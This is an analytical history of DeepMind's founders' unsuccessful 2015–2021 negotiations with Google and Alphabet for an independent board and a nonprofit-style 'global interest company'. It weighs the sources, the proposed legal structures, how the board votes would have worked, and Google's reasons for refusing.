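# DeepMind's failed attempts to gain autonomy from Google and Alphabet, 2015 to 2021

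## DeepMind, Google and the record of their dispute

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in January 2014. In the years after the sale, its founders negotiated with Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for a legal structure and a board of directors that neither company could overrule. Google ended those talks in April 2021. DeepMind remained a wholly owned subsidiary, so its parent could appoint and remove its directors. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

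Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a long article in The Economist's magazine *1843* in March 2019, dates the company's official start to 15 November 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a New Zealander. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's schooldays. He later ran the "applied" division, which looked for practical uses for the laboratory's research in health, energy and other fields (Turner and Bergen, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, 2019).

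DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The company's mission statement was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Much of the later dispute makes sense only if one takes that goal literally, as the founders did. Because they expected to build AGI, they had far more reason than makers of ordinary software to care who would appoint their directors in twenty years' time.

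### The sale and its conditions

DeepMind's early investors had strong views about AI. Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, and Elon Musk invested later. DeepMind's first well-known result was a program that learned to play old Atari video games by trial and error. A demonstration won over Larry Page, then Google's chief executive.

Accounts differ on why the founders sold. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported that Hassabis had always told his staff DeepMind would stay independent, but changed his mind when the big technology companies began bidding for researchers. In 2012 Google had paid $44 million to hire the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. But Hodson wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing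 games. Both accounts can be true, because cash that covers a start-up's bills for a few years is not much in an auction like the one for Hinton.

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology. Later accounts usually say the ban also covered surveillance. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions, while Google did. Reports of the price Google paid also vary, from $600 million in Hodson's article to $650 million in the Times.

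Some people close to DeepMind thought the conditions were not enough. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, described how Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to block the sale. In his account, Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry" during an hour-long call from a closet at a party in Los Angeles.

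It is hard to judge how much legal force the promise of a board had. Hodson reported that in the year before the sale the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control any core AGI technology that DeepMind created. His source, a person familiar with the transaction, considered this solid legal protection rather than a cosmetic concession. A second source told him that all three founders sat on the panel. If this description is right, the agreement had a large gap, because it covered only technology that did not yet exist and left Google with an owner's ordinary rights over everything short of AGI.

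### The meeting at SpaceX

Google did convene a board. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, reported that it first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson called the board a "safety council" and wrote that Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among those who attended. He also called it the council's "first and only meeting". Musk decided the council was worthless.

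Isaacson implies an earlier date for the meeting, since he writes that Musk afterwards hosted dinners about AI safety and saw President Obama in May 2015. The Times date looks more reliable, because it is an exact day sourced to three people and fits the rest of the chronology better. Metz and colleagues placed the meeting about a month after Musk's July 2015 birthday party, where Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Isaacson dated that quarrel to 2013, but Musk dated it to 2015 in his April 2026 court testimony, as reported by Fortune (2026).

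The later date also helps to explain why the board failed. By then Musk, its host, and Google's chief executive were barely speaking. A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, which led to the founding of OpenAI, a rival laboratory, before the end of the year. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board. However useful DeepMind's board might have been, DeepMind could hardly have kept sharing its research plans with people who were setting up a competitor.

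In 2019, however, Hodson wrote of the Ethics Board as still existing, with the founders on it. He did not say whether it was the same body that had met at SpaceX. The two may have been separate, or one may have been a reconstituted version of the other. Google and DeepMind never published a list of members.

### Alphabet and the people on Google's side

On 10 August 2015, four days before the Times's date for the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new holding company, Alphabet. Alphabet would own Google and a number of smaller companies that it called "bets", in fields such as health research and internet access. Until then, a unit that wanted distance from Google's search and advertising business had to leave the company. Under the new structure, it could leave Google but keep the same owner and its funding. Participants in the DeepMind talks called such a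 move "Alphabetization".

Becoming an Alphabet bet would not have made DeepMind independent. It would still have been a wholly owned subsidiary, so the founders also wanted a board and a company form of their own. Being a bet had risks too. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had taken an interest in the subsidiaries that lost money, and one of them, the internet provider Google Fiber, went on hiatus once it became clear that a return would take decades. Hodson reported that AI researchers wondered in private whether DeepMind would go the same way, which they called being "Porated".

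Six people on Google's side recur in accounts of the talks:

- Larry Page, co-founder of Google, ran it until 2015 and then ran Alphabet until December 2019.
- Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, was Alphabet's president over the same years.
- Sundar Pichai became Google's chief executive in 2015 and took over Alphabet as well in December 2019.
- David Drummond was the chief legal officer, first of Google and then of Alphabet, until January 2020.
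- Don Harrison led corporate development, the department that negotiates Google's acquisitions.
- Kent Walker headed Google's legal department and, from 2018, its global affairs.

Page mattered most at the start. Hodson described him as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and as a sympathiser, because Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Page, Brin and Drummond all gave up their posts within about two months of each other, so DeepMind finished the talks with different counterparts from those it had started with.

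The main dates:

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 10 August 2015: Google announces the creation of Alphabet.
- 14 August 2015: DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beats the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.
- November 2018: DeepMind's health team learns that it will become part of Google.
- August 2019: Suleyman goes on leave.
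- December 2019: Pichai succeeds Page as chief executive of Alphabet.
- April 2021: DeepMind tells its staff that the talks are over.

### The four main accounts

Most of this story comes from four pieces of journalism, which do not all rely on the same kind of evidence. Very little comes from public documents.

Hodson's 2019 article is the only one of the four from the period itself. He spoke to 25 people, including current and former employees and investors, most of them anonymous because the company had not authorised them to talk. Hassabis refused several requests for an interview, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Hodson therefore relies on one unnamed person for the existence and content of that agreement, and on a second for the founders' seats on the panel. He was writing in the middle of the negotiations but did not mention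 them, so his sources either did not know about them or kept quiet. The founders were by then asking for something stronger than the 2014 agreement, which is a reason for caution about his source's confidence in it.

The talks became public on 21 May 2021, when Parmy Olson, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, published "Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent", relying on people familiar with the founders' plans. The Verge followed the same day with "DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google", which included a statement from the company. A DeepMind spokesperson said that it had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years, and that it had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. This confirmed that the two sides had discussed the matter, and the spokesperson did not dispute that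 the talks had ended. The words "within the Alphabet group" make the founders' request sound much more modest than it did in Olson's report, which said they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's.

Olson, by then a columnist at Bloomberg, returned to the subject in her book *Supremacy* (2024), a double portrait of Hassabis and Altman. In her own summary of the book, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she introduced them as "two utopian dreamers". She is at least as interested in motive and character as in contracts. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, she traced Hassabis's ambition to a chess championship in his teens, where it struck him that the players could be using their brains to cure disease. Olson wrote both the book and the 2021 article, and she probably drew on some of the same people for both, so they are not independent confirmations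 where they agree.

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) is the most recent account and the one with the best access. Hassabis, who had turned Hodson down, talked to Sebastian Mallaby for more than thirty hours. Mallaby also drew on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and on rivals such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The book is by far the best source on what the founders thought they were doing.

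That access also means relying on people who were looking back years later and had a stake in how the story was told. Hassabis never left. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he was giving up the job of chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, so he remains a senior officer of the group whose control he once tried to limit. Suleyman, whose removal from DeepMind is part of the story, left Google in 2022 and joined Microsoft, one of its main competitors, in 2024. Both men have reasons to shade their accounts, though in different directions, so a point on which they agree deserves more trust than one that comes from either alone.

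Google's side is much less well documented. None of the six executives listed above has published an account of the talks, and their views are known mostly from other people's recollections of what they said in meetings.

During the negotiations the two sides worked on term sheets, which list the main terms of an intended deal and are usually not legally binding. No outsider has seen them. The text of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement is not public either. The effect of such a contract depends almost entirely on its exact terms, such as who could dismiss a director, who would decide that a system counted as AGI, and what would happen to the laboratory's funding if the two sides fell out.

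## What the founders wanted and the structures they designed

According to Hodson's source, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement covered only AGI. The founders wanted arrangements that would also bind Google in the years before AGI, when most decisions about how to build it would arise.

### The argument for independence

The founders reasoned that powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", according to Olson's 2021 report, quoted in The Verge. If DeepMind succeeded, its technology would change work, medicine and war for billions of people who owned no Alphabet shares. Alphabet's directors answered to shareholders and, however good their intentions, would have no duty to put those people first.

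Governments normally protect outsiders from what a company makes, but the founders thought governments were unlikely to act. Olson told Tech Policy Press in 2024 that the lack of proper oversight was a big reason for the attempt to leave Google. There was even less regulation during the talks than when she spoke. The European Commission proposed its AI Act only in April 2021, the month the talks ended.

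The remaining safeguard was the goodwill of the people in charge. Page was sympathetic, but he or the founders could retire or change their minds. The founders therefore wanted a structure that would hold without relying on trust.

DeepMind's work with British hospitals shows why a promise was not enough. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that "at no stage" would the company link patient data to Google accounts or services. Two years later Google took over the health team. DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. Even if that was right, other people would now have to keep Suleyman's promise.

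This is a strong argument, even for someone who thinks well of Google and doubts that AGI is close. It requires only a fair chance that AGI will arrive one day, because an owner will give up control of a technology much more readily before it is worth anything. The argument also applies to the founders, since anyone who doubts that Hassabis should control AGI has a good reason to want independent directors.

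### A separate Alphabet company

The smallest change would have been to move DeepMind out of Google and place it directly under Alphabet. Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, wrote that Google's executives proposed this to the founders, and that DeepMind would have reported its own profits and losses. Alphabet would have owned all the shares and covered any losses. Alphabet would hardly have needed a special licence, since a sole owner can usually arrange to use what its company invents.

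Suleyman set up the Applied division to show that DeepMind could support itself as a business. About twenty researchers in another team, DeepMind for Google, worked on YouTube's recommendations and the targeting of Google's advertisements. A source who knew the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half the money these improvements brought in. Even so, separate accounts would mostly have shown how far DeepMind was from covering its costs. In 2017, according to Hodson, it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million.

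The founders wanted the new company to be directed by a "3-3-3 board" of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Olson describes a board with the same make-up but as part of the later plan for a global interest company, so the founders seem to have kept the idea when the design changed. In her account, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would have represented DeepMind, Page, Brin and Pichai would have represented the parent, and the other three members would have been independent commercial directors.

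Alphabet could easily have dismissed such a board. Under British company law, shareholders can ordinarily remove a director by a simple majority vote, regardless of the director's contract, and Alphabet would have held every vote. Alphabet could have promised in a separate contract not to use its votes that way, but enforcing that contract would have fallen to directors it could dismiss.

### The global interest company

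The founders planned a company without shareholders, which they called a global interest company. It would run AI openly and for the benefit of humanity, and Olson compares it to a branch of the United Nations. To design it, the founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms, and consulted a leading British specialist in business disputes who had worked on deals for Shell, Vodafone and BHP Billiton.

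British law has no such form, so the lawyers needed an existing one to build on. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the financial site Invezz's summary of Olson's newspaper report, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure common among nonprofits as two of the options. The nonprofit structure was the company limited by guarantee.

Most British companies are limited by shares. Under Part 1 of the Companies Act 2006, *General introductory provisions*, members of such a company are liable only for what they have not yet paid for their shares. Members of a company limited by guarantee instead promise to contribute up to a maximum agreed in advance, often £1, if the company is wound up. Section 11 extends that promise to anyone who left within the previous year, for debts the company ran up before they left.

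A company limited by guarantee was useful to DeepMind because nobody can own one in the usual sense. Its members control it much as shareholders control a share company, as Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee* explains, but they have no shares to sell. Alphabet therefore could not have regained control by buying out the other members, and a rival could not have bought DeepMind.

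British law does not stop a guarantee company from paying its profits to its members, even though the form is popular with charities. According to Company Law Club, any ban normally comes from the company's articles, which are its own rules. The members can also remove directors by a simple majority, and a three-quarters majority can usually rewrite the articles. Control of DeepMind would therefore have depended on who the members were. Alphabet would have kept as much control as before if it had been the only member, while a group of independent trustees would have had the final say if they had been the members instead.

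According to Olson, Hassabis and Suleyman told more than 300 employees at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would become a nonprofit in which Google held some of the shares. But a guarantee company cannot register with share capital, according to *Companies Act 2006 part 1* by ACCA, a professional body for accountants. The founders may have changed the plan after the retreat or described it loosely. They could also have planned two companies, with a guarantee company owning an ordinary share company in which Google kept a stake. That would account for both the guarantee company and Google's shares, but the rights attached to those shares would then have mattered as much as the guarantee company's rules.

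Two boards would have directed the global interest company. A nine-member operating board would have run the business and decided by majority vote. A board of six independent trustees would have made sure that DeepMind kept to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would have published the trustees' names and decisions, which Google never did for the ethics board that met at SpaceX.

The founders sought very well-known people as trustees. Olson reported that they approached Barack Obama, as well as a former US vice-president and a former head of the CIA, and one well-informed source told her that several of those approached had agreed. In her Tech Policy Press interview, she mentioned Al Gore and people connected to the United Nations and to universities. A famous trustee is hard to ignore, since Google would have received bad publicity if Obama had resigned in protest. But few former presidents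 have the time or training to judge whether a new model is dangerous, so the trustees would have needed their own technical staff.

Alphabet would have paid most of the bills and received an exclusive licence in return. In one passage, Olson says the licence would have covered DeepMind's innovations for improving Google's search, while most of the laboratory's money and people went to medicine, health care and climate change. In another, she calls it an exclusive licence agreement with Google without specifying its scope. The scope matters because an exclusive licence normally shuts out everyone except the company that holds it. A licence for search would have left DeepMind free to share a new drug with the world. If the licence had covered everything, Alphabet would have kept most of the commercial value of owning DeepMind and been the only customer of an organisation meant to benefit humanity.

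According to people at the retreat, employees there loved the plan, which would let them keep their tech company salaries while working on the world's problems.

### Pichai's split and the $15 billion version

Pichai proposed dividing DeepMind in two. The Applied division would have become an ordinary Google department, and the research side would have become a separate company with its own board. That company would still have needed Google's money, and Google would presumably have wanted a licence to the company's discoveries in exchange.

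The split made some sense, because AGI was much more likely to come from the research side, and software for hospitals or data centres did not need a former president to oversee it. But the research company would have lost the people whose job was to bring in revenue. The split would also have affected the founders unequally, since Applied was Suleyman's division.

Google's leaders signed a term sheet for another version that promised DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, according to a source familiar with the document who spoke to Olson. DeepMind would have partly separated from Google, with Alphabet keeping some of the ownership. A board of trustees would have overseen the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Olson's account, the founders then worked out the global interest company based on this offer, so the two designs overlap, and both seem to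 include the operating board and the exclusive licence.

The ten-year commitment came to $1.5 billion a year, about four times what DeepMind lost in 2017. A board that has to ask its parent company for a budget every year is not very independent, however its members vote, and the commitment would have mostly solved this problem. But it was in a term sheet and would still have had to be included in a final contract.

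### How the nine directors would have voted

On a board of three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, a motion would need five votes to pass by majority. If the DeepMind and Alphabet directors voted against each other, either side would need two of the independents to win. For example, if Google wanted to put a new system into a product and the founders thought it unsafe, the side with the support of at least two independents would decide whether it went ahead.

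This balance depends on each side voting as a bloc:

| How the six insiders vote | Founders' side | Alphabet's side | Independents the founders' side needs | Independents Alphabet's side needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs hold | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| One founder joins Alphabet | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two founders join Alphabet | 1 | 5 | Cannot win | 0 |
| One Alphabet director joins the founders | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

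If each independent were equally likely to vote either way, united founders would win half the time. If one founder voted with Alphabet, the other two would win only one time in eight, because they would need all three independents.

The founders did disagree about questions that such a board would have faced. Olson reports that Hassabis planned to stop improving DeepMind's models when AGI came near and to bring in the world's best mathematicians and scientists to analyse them. Hassabis had Terence Tao in mind, among others, and compared the idea to assembling the Avengers. Suleyman thought that Hassabis relied too much on numbers and theory, and that AI would be safe only if people governed it. If the board had voted on whether to stop work and call in the mathematicians when AGI was close, the founders could easily have split. Alphabet's bloc might have split too, since Page cared about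 AGI for its own sake.

The vote also depends on who appoints the independents and their replacements. If Alphabet had filled those seats, it would in time have had a majority on every question, and so would the founders if they had filled them. To keep the balance, both sides would have had to approve each appointment, or an outside body would have had to make it.

Even a perfectly balanced board would have left DeepMind dependent on Google for money and computers, because DeepMind trained its systems on Google's machines and spent far more than it earned. If the board had voted against Google on something important, Google could have accepted the result and then, without breaking any rule, offered fewer computers the next year. The directors would have known this before they voted. A fixed sum over ten years would have helped, but DeepMind would still have had to buy its computing somewhere,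 and leaving Google's machines would have been slow and expensive. An exclusive licence covering all its work would have increased the dependence, because DeepMind could not have sold its technology to anyone else to replace Google's money.

A final contract could have dealt with some of this by setting the amount of computing as well as the cash. Such a contract would have been hard to draft because nobody knew in 2017 how much computing AGI research would need ten years later.

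### Safeguards without definitions

DeepMind's own staff raised a more basic question about how the new rules for working with Google would be enforced. Suleyman said he wanted the rules to be legally binding, but according to Olson, neither he nor the other leaders could explain how this would work in practice. Staff got no clear answer on whether DeepMind could sue if Google later decided to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

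Whether an independent DeepMind could have controlled Google's use of its technology would have depended on the final contract. If DeepMind had owned the technology, it could have licensed it to Google for some uses and not others, and sued if Google broke the terms. To make this work, the contract would have had to define the banned uses and give DeepMind a right to inspect what Google was doing. DeepMind's directors would also have had to be willing to sue the company that paid their staff. A lawsuit was almost unthinkable as long as DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary.

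DeepMind staff worked on guidelines that would forbid the use of its AI for human rights abuses or, more generally, for "bad purposes", but the founders had not defined that term and nobody could tell staff what it covered. Military work shows how hard it is to define. Under Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, Google supplied image recognition that could help drones identify targets. Many people would call that a weapons use, but it is harder to say the same of software that schedules repairs for military aircraft, or of a general model that an army uses to write emails. The question became practical in 2026, when Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon over the objections of employees such as Alex Turner, who described the dispute in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

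DeepMind also had very few people to work on these definitions. In 2017 its leaders told *Wired* that the ethics team would grow to 25 within a year. Olson found that it reached only 15, and that by 2020, when DeepMind had nearly a thousand employees, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics. Only two of those had doctorates and did academic research on ethics. A former executive told her that the team stayed small because the leaders were too absorbed in separating from Google. If so, campaigning for a board left them less time to work out what the board would enforce.

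The six trustees could have defined the banned uses after they took office. Founders often settle who will decide before they settle what the decisions will be, so it would be unfair to expect a complete code of conduct at this stage. Trustees can also handle cases that a fixed list of banned uses would miss because nobody foresaw them. But they would have needed the power to enforce their definitions. Olson describes their task as keeping DeepMind to its mission, and does not indicate what they could have done if the operating board had overruled them.

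### Safety or control

Olson asks whether the founders wanted to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands or simply to keep control of it. Some employees suspected the founders naively hoped to keep building AGI with Google's money while deciding for themselves what happened to AGI.

There is good evidence that the founders cared about more than power. Olson said in a 2024 interview on the podcast Keen On America that they turned down $800 million from Facebook, $150 million more than Google offered. Mark Zuckerberg had refused an ethics board whose independent members would have had legal control of AGI. People who want only to stay in charge do not usually give up $150 million to share control with outsiders. The later designs would also have limited the founders. Alphabet's three directors and two independents could have outvoted them, and trustees with real powers could have held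 them to a mission they might later have wanted to drop.

The evidence for the other motive is almost as good. Hodson wrote that Hassabis had tried to protect DeepMind's independence from the start and was reluctant, as many founders are, to hand over a company he had built. He also wanted scientific recognition. According to Olson, he told his engineers that two or three Nobel prizes within ten years would be a measure of success, and DeepMind was less likely to win them if it had to work on improving advertisements. Suleyman seems to have been less keen on independent oversight when it applied to his own division. Mike Bracken, a member of the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, asked him to give the panel's members the powers of non-executive directors. Several people familiar with the exchange told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed, though a DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection"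 of it.

The founders probably saw little conflict between safety and their own control, because they thought AGI would be safer in their hands than in Google's. Up to a point, both aims required independence from Google, since nobody can enforce a safety rule against an owner who is free to cancel it. The aims conflicted over limits on the founders themselves. A plan concerned mainly with safety would have given a good deal of attention to the trustees' powers and the list of banned uses. Although safety was a real aim, DeepMind left those parts vaguest and was much more precise about the parts that would have freed it from Google, such as the seats on the operating board and the ten years of funding.

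## Google's case for keeping DeepMind

Google's executives were the first to propose moving DeepMind out of Google. Page's goals for Alphabet help explain why Google later refused.

### Page's reasons for separation

Page wanted a company that was easier to run. In the letter announcing Alphabet, which Page and Pichai reprinted in their *2015 Founders' Letter*, he wrote that Google was operating well but could be "cleaner and more accountable". Businesses "far afield" of its main internet products, such as a team making a glucose-sensing contact lens and a company studying longevity, would move out of Google. Liedtke (2015) reported in *Google founder hopes Alphabet spells innovation* that Page gave a San Francisco audience the same explanation that November. He said Alphabet would free engineers and scientists to work on things that had little to do with search or advertising, and would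 spare them some bureaucracy.

Separation would also make Google's profits look better. Page promised that Alphabet would report Google's results separately from those of the bets, so investors could see what search and advertising earned without the losses of the more speculative ventures. Moving a loss-making laboratory from Google's results to those of the bets would not change Alphabet's total profit, but it would improve Google's results, which investors cared about most.

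Page promised Alphabet's businesses "strong leaders and independence", but in the same letter he wrote that he and Brin would choose each chief executive, set that person's pay and decide how much capital each business received. He was offering executives freedom in running their businesses, and his plan did not provide for directors whom the parent could not dismiss. Limiting the parent's power was not among his reasons for creating Alphabet. Google's eventual refusal to give DeepMind autonomy was therefore less of a reversal than it first appears, although Google had by then signed a $15 billion term sheet that went well beyond anything in Page's letter.

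### Pichai's strategic argument

Pichai thought DeepMind did not belong among Alphabet's bets. In Mallaby's account, he argued that the bets were for work unrelated to Google's core business, whereas AI was becoming central to search and cloud computing, and that Google should not give up the scientists who were best at it.

Pichai was publicly counting DeepMind among Google's strengths some months before he objected to letting it go. In his part of the founders' letter, written soon after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, he predicted a move "from mobile first to an AI first world". AI already filtered spam, translated web pages and found people's photos. He wrote that Google had been building "the best AI team and tools for years", and cited AlphaGo as his example of a recent breakthrough. Page's letter also supports his case. Page did not list DeepMind among the businesses that would leave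 Google, and he praised Google Photos and Google Now, which both used machine learning, as examples of what Google would go on doing.

The founders could reply that Google had little need to own DeepMind if an exclusive licence let it use everything DeepMind invented. Pichai's reported remarks do not address this argument, but he had a good answer. A licence covers inventions once they exist. Much of a laboratory's value to its owner comes from choosing which problems to work on and, later, from researchers helping engineers make a system cheap enough for a billion people to use. No contract could list those tasks ten years ahead. As long as Google owned DeepMind, Pichai could ask for fifty researchers to move to search. With a 3-3-3 board, he would have needed the support of two of the three independents if the founders objected. Google would have been paying DeepMind's whole budget without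 being able to direct its work on a technology Google considered essential.

Alphabet's accounts fit this argument less well. At the end of 2022, more than a year and a half after the talks ended, Alphabet still reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets". In Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023), Porat announced that DeepMind would move to corporate costs. She said Alphabet consolidated a bet into Google only when the bet supported Google's products or Alphabet broadly, and that DeepMind's research was now "core" to the group's future. This is almost exactly Pichai's principle, but both executives presented the change as a response to collaboration that had grown over the previous few years. The "Other Bets" label did not determine DeepMind's legal structure, and DeepMind never became a separate Alphabet company in the founders' sense. Still, the timing suggests that in 2016 or 2017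 Pichai was predicting DeepMind's importance to Google's products more than describing it. The accounting also removed one of the original attractions of separation, since by 2022 Google's reported profits already excluded DeepMind's losses.

Google also had another very strong AI laboratory, Google Brain, which it would have kept if DeepMind had left in 2017. Brain's scientists helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, that year. On the same call, Pichai told investors that the first language model Google would release was LaMDA, which it had built without DeepMind.

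The forecast proved right. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind and Brain to speed up its work. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Because Google owned both laboratories, one chief executive could make the decision. If DeepMind had been independent when ChatGPT came out, Google would have had to negotiate for its help during an emergency. In a message to staff published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Pichai said that the app built on the merged laboratory's Gemini models had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026.

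Owning DeepMind did not guarantee that Google would keep its scientists, though. In 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left to start a company, and Google agreed to invest in it, Axios reported. Google preferred a stake in their company to no connection with them. Hodson had similarly said of DeepMind in 2019 that Google was better off having the talent work for it by proxy than seeing it go to Facebook or Apple. Pichai's argument therefore depended on a guess that most of DeepMind's researchers would stay if Google said no. If he had expected them to leave with Hassabis, a partial spin-out would have been the safer way to keep their work.

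Critics have also questioned how well Pichai understood AI's potential. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, describes him as sounding "a bit myopic" about it around 2017 and says Page and Brin grasped it better. Pichai's position was easy to hold for someone who expected AI to make search somewhat better. Someone who expected AGI would have had even more commercial reason to keep DeepMind, but would also have had to take the founders' worry much more seriously, because control of such an important technology would matter more to everyone outside Google.

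### The owner's argument

Google's other reported reason was money. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* says Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure did not make sense given how much money Google had already put in. Singh mentions the purchase price and the continuing cost of a unit that made no profit. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reports that Google waived repayment of £1.1 billion in 2019 alone.

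Google's past spending on DeepMind was a weak reason to refuse autonomy, because keeping the lab would not recover that money. Future spending was a stronger reason. A company that owns a laboratory covers its losses in the hope of owning something valuable at the end. Under the $15 billion plan, Google would have kept paying, but it would have owned less of DeepMind and shared control of any success with trustees it had not chosen. It already owned all of DeepMind for about the same kind of money. It is quite hard to see what Alphabet's shareholders would have gained from the concession, unless the founders were likely to leave without it.

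Google could also have argued that ownership was good for DeepMind. OpenAI was projecting losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), nearly as much as the term sheet promised DeepMind for a whole decade. An independent DeepMind with only that sum would have had to find much more money just as frontier research became expensive. Hassabis said at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about things like advertising. Nobody in 2017 knew what frontier research would cost in 2026, so Google can't claim to have foreseen this. But an owner with large profits can raise a laboratory's budget when costs jump, which a fixed ten-year endowment doesn't allow.

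The terms of the acquisition weaken Google's argument as DeepMind's owner. Google beat a higher offer from Facebook by promising independent oversight, so that promise was in effect a condition of the sale. Google could not then fairly call a demand for such oversight unreasonable.

The strength of Google's argument depends on the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If Hodson's source described it correctly, the founders could hold Google to its promise on AGI, the most valuable thing DeepMind could make. But when they asked for their own board over the whole laboratory, they were trying to renegotiate the sale, and Google was entitled to ask what it would get in return. Google's argument is therefore strong against the spin-out but weak against any request that it keep the promise it made in 2014.

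### Who the trustees would have answered to

Google could also have made an argument about accountability. This argument is a reconstruction. In the reported exchanges, Brin's complaint about outside reviewers comes closest to it, while Pichai's objections were about strategy. It is still worth considering because it is the only argument on Google's side that appeals to the public interest, as DeepMind's founders did.

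If the six trustees had held back a medical system for two years out of excessive caution and patients had died as a result, it is not clear who could have removed them. The founders' design was meant to stop Google from doing so, and patients would have had no vote. Even Obama, a former president, would not have been elected to oversee an AI laboratory in London. Publishing the trustees' names and decisions would have let outsiders criticise them but not replace them. Alphabet's shareholders, by contrast, elect its directors every year and can sue them if they neglect their duties.

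In practice, Alphabet's directors answer mostly to Page and Brin. The two hold shares that carry ten votes each, which gave them a majority of the votes throughout the talks, so the other shareholders could not have removed a director both men supported. The original objection from DeepMind's founders also stands, since people who owned no Alphabet shares would have had no say.

The trustees' lack of accountability was a real fault in the founders' plan, but it doesn't follow that Alphabet's board was the right body to decide. Fixed terms would have helped, as would letting universities or public bodies appoint some of the trustees. Google could have asked for changes like these if accountability had been its main worry. In principle, elected governments should probably make such decisions, rather than a company or a panel of eminent people, but that was not on offer during the talks.

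### Drummond's position and Google's public silence

Drummond reportedly agreed with the founders' safety aims but still refused the spin-out. Someone can consistently believe that powerful AI needs careful oversight and that changing the lab's owner is a clumsy way to get it. Safety staff inside Google can, at least in principle, influence all of Google's products, while an independent DeepMind could have influenced them only through the terms of a licence. A separate laboratory might also have compromised on safety to raise money.

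To answer the founders' argument, Drummond needed to offer a safeguard that Google could not cancel, such as a wider version of the 2014 agreement that an outside party could enforce in court. Google would still have owned every share. Instead, in 2021 DeepMind got oversight by a Google ethics board whose members, according to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, were mostly senior Google executives. Whether that oversight is adequate depends on how far those executives can be trusted.

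Google does not seem to have defended its refusal in public. When Olson's story appeared in May 2021, The Verge's article carried no comment from Google, only a statement from DeepMind's spokesperson, added three days later, that did not explain why the talks had ended. The argument about money comes from Olson's unnamed sources, who may have been on DeepMind's side, so it could be DeepMind's account of Google's reasoning. Olson did not know which executive told Hassabis that the talks were over, and told Keen On America only that she assumed it was Pichai. The assumption is reasonable, since by then he ran both Google and Alphabet, but the link between his objection in the early years and the decision in 2021 is therefore an inference. The nearest thing to an official explanation is still Porat's answer to a Goldman Sachs analyst's question about costs in February 2023.

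## Whether an agreement was ever close, 2015 to 2021

For much of 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders believed they were within months of a deal, and Google's executives gave them some reason to. In Mallaby's account, the two sides reached a term sheet in the summer of 2016 and signed another in 2018. Between the two term sheets, Hassabis and Suleyman told their whole staff that DeepMind was going to leave.

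How close DeepMind and Google came to an agreement depends on what counts as a commitment. A term sheet is a stronger commitment than an executive's promise in a meeting, but only a final contract would have bound Google. Alphabet's board would almost certainly have had to approve that contract first, because Alphabet would have been giving up control of a subsidiary on which it was spending hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Nobody has reported that the two sides signed a final contract.

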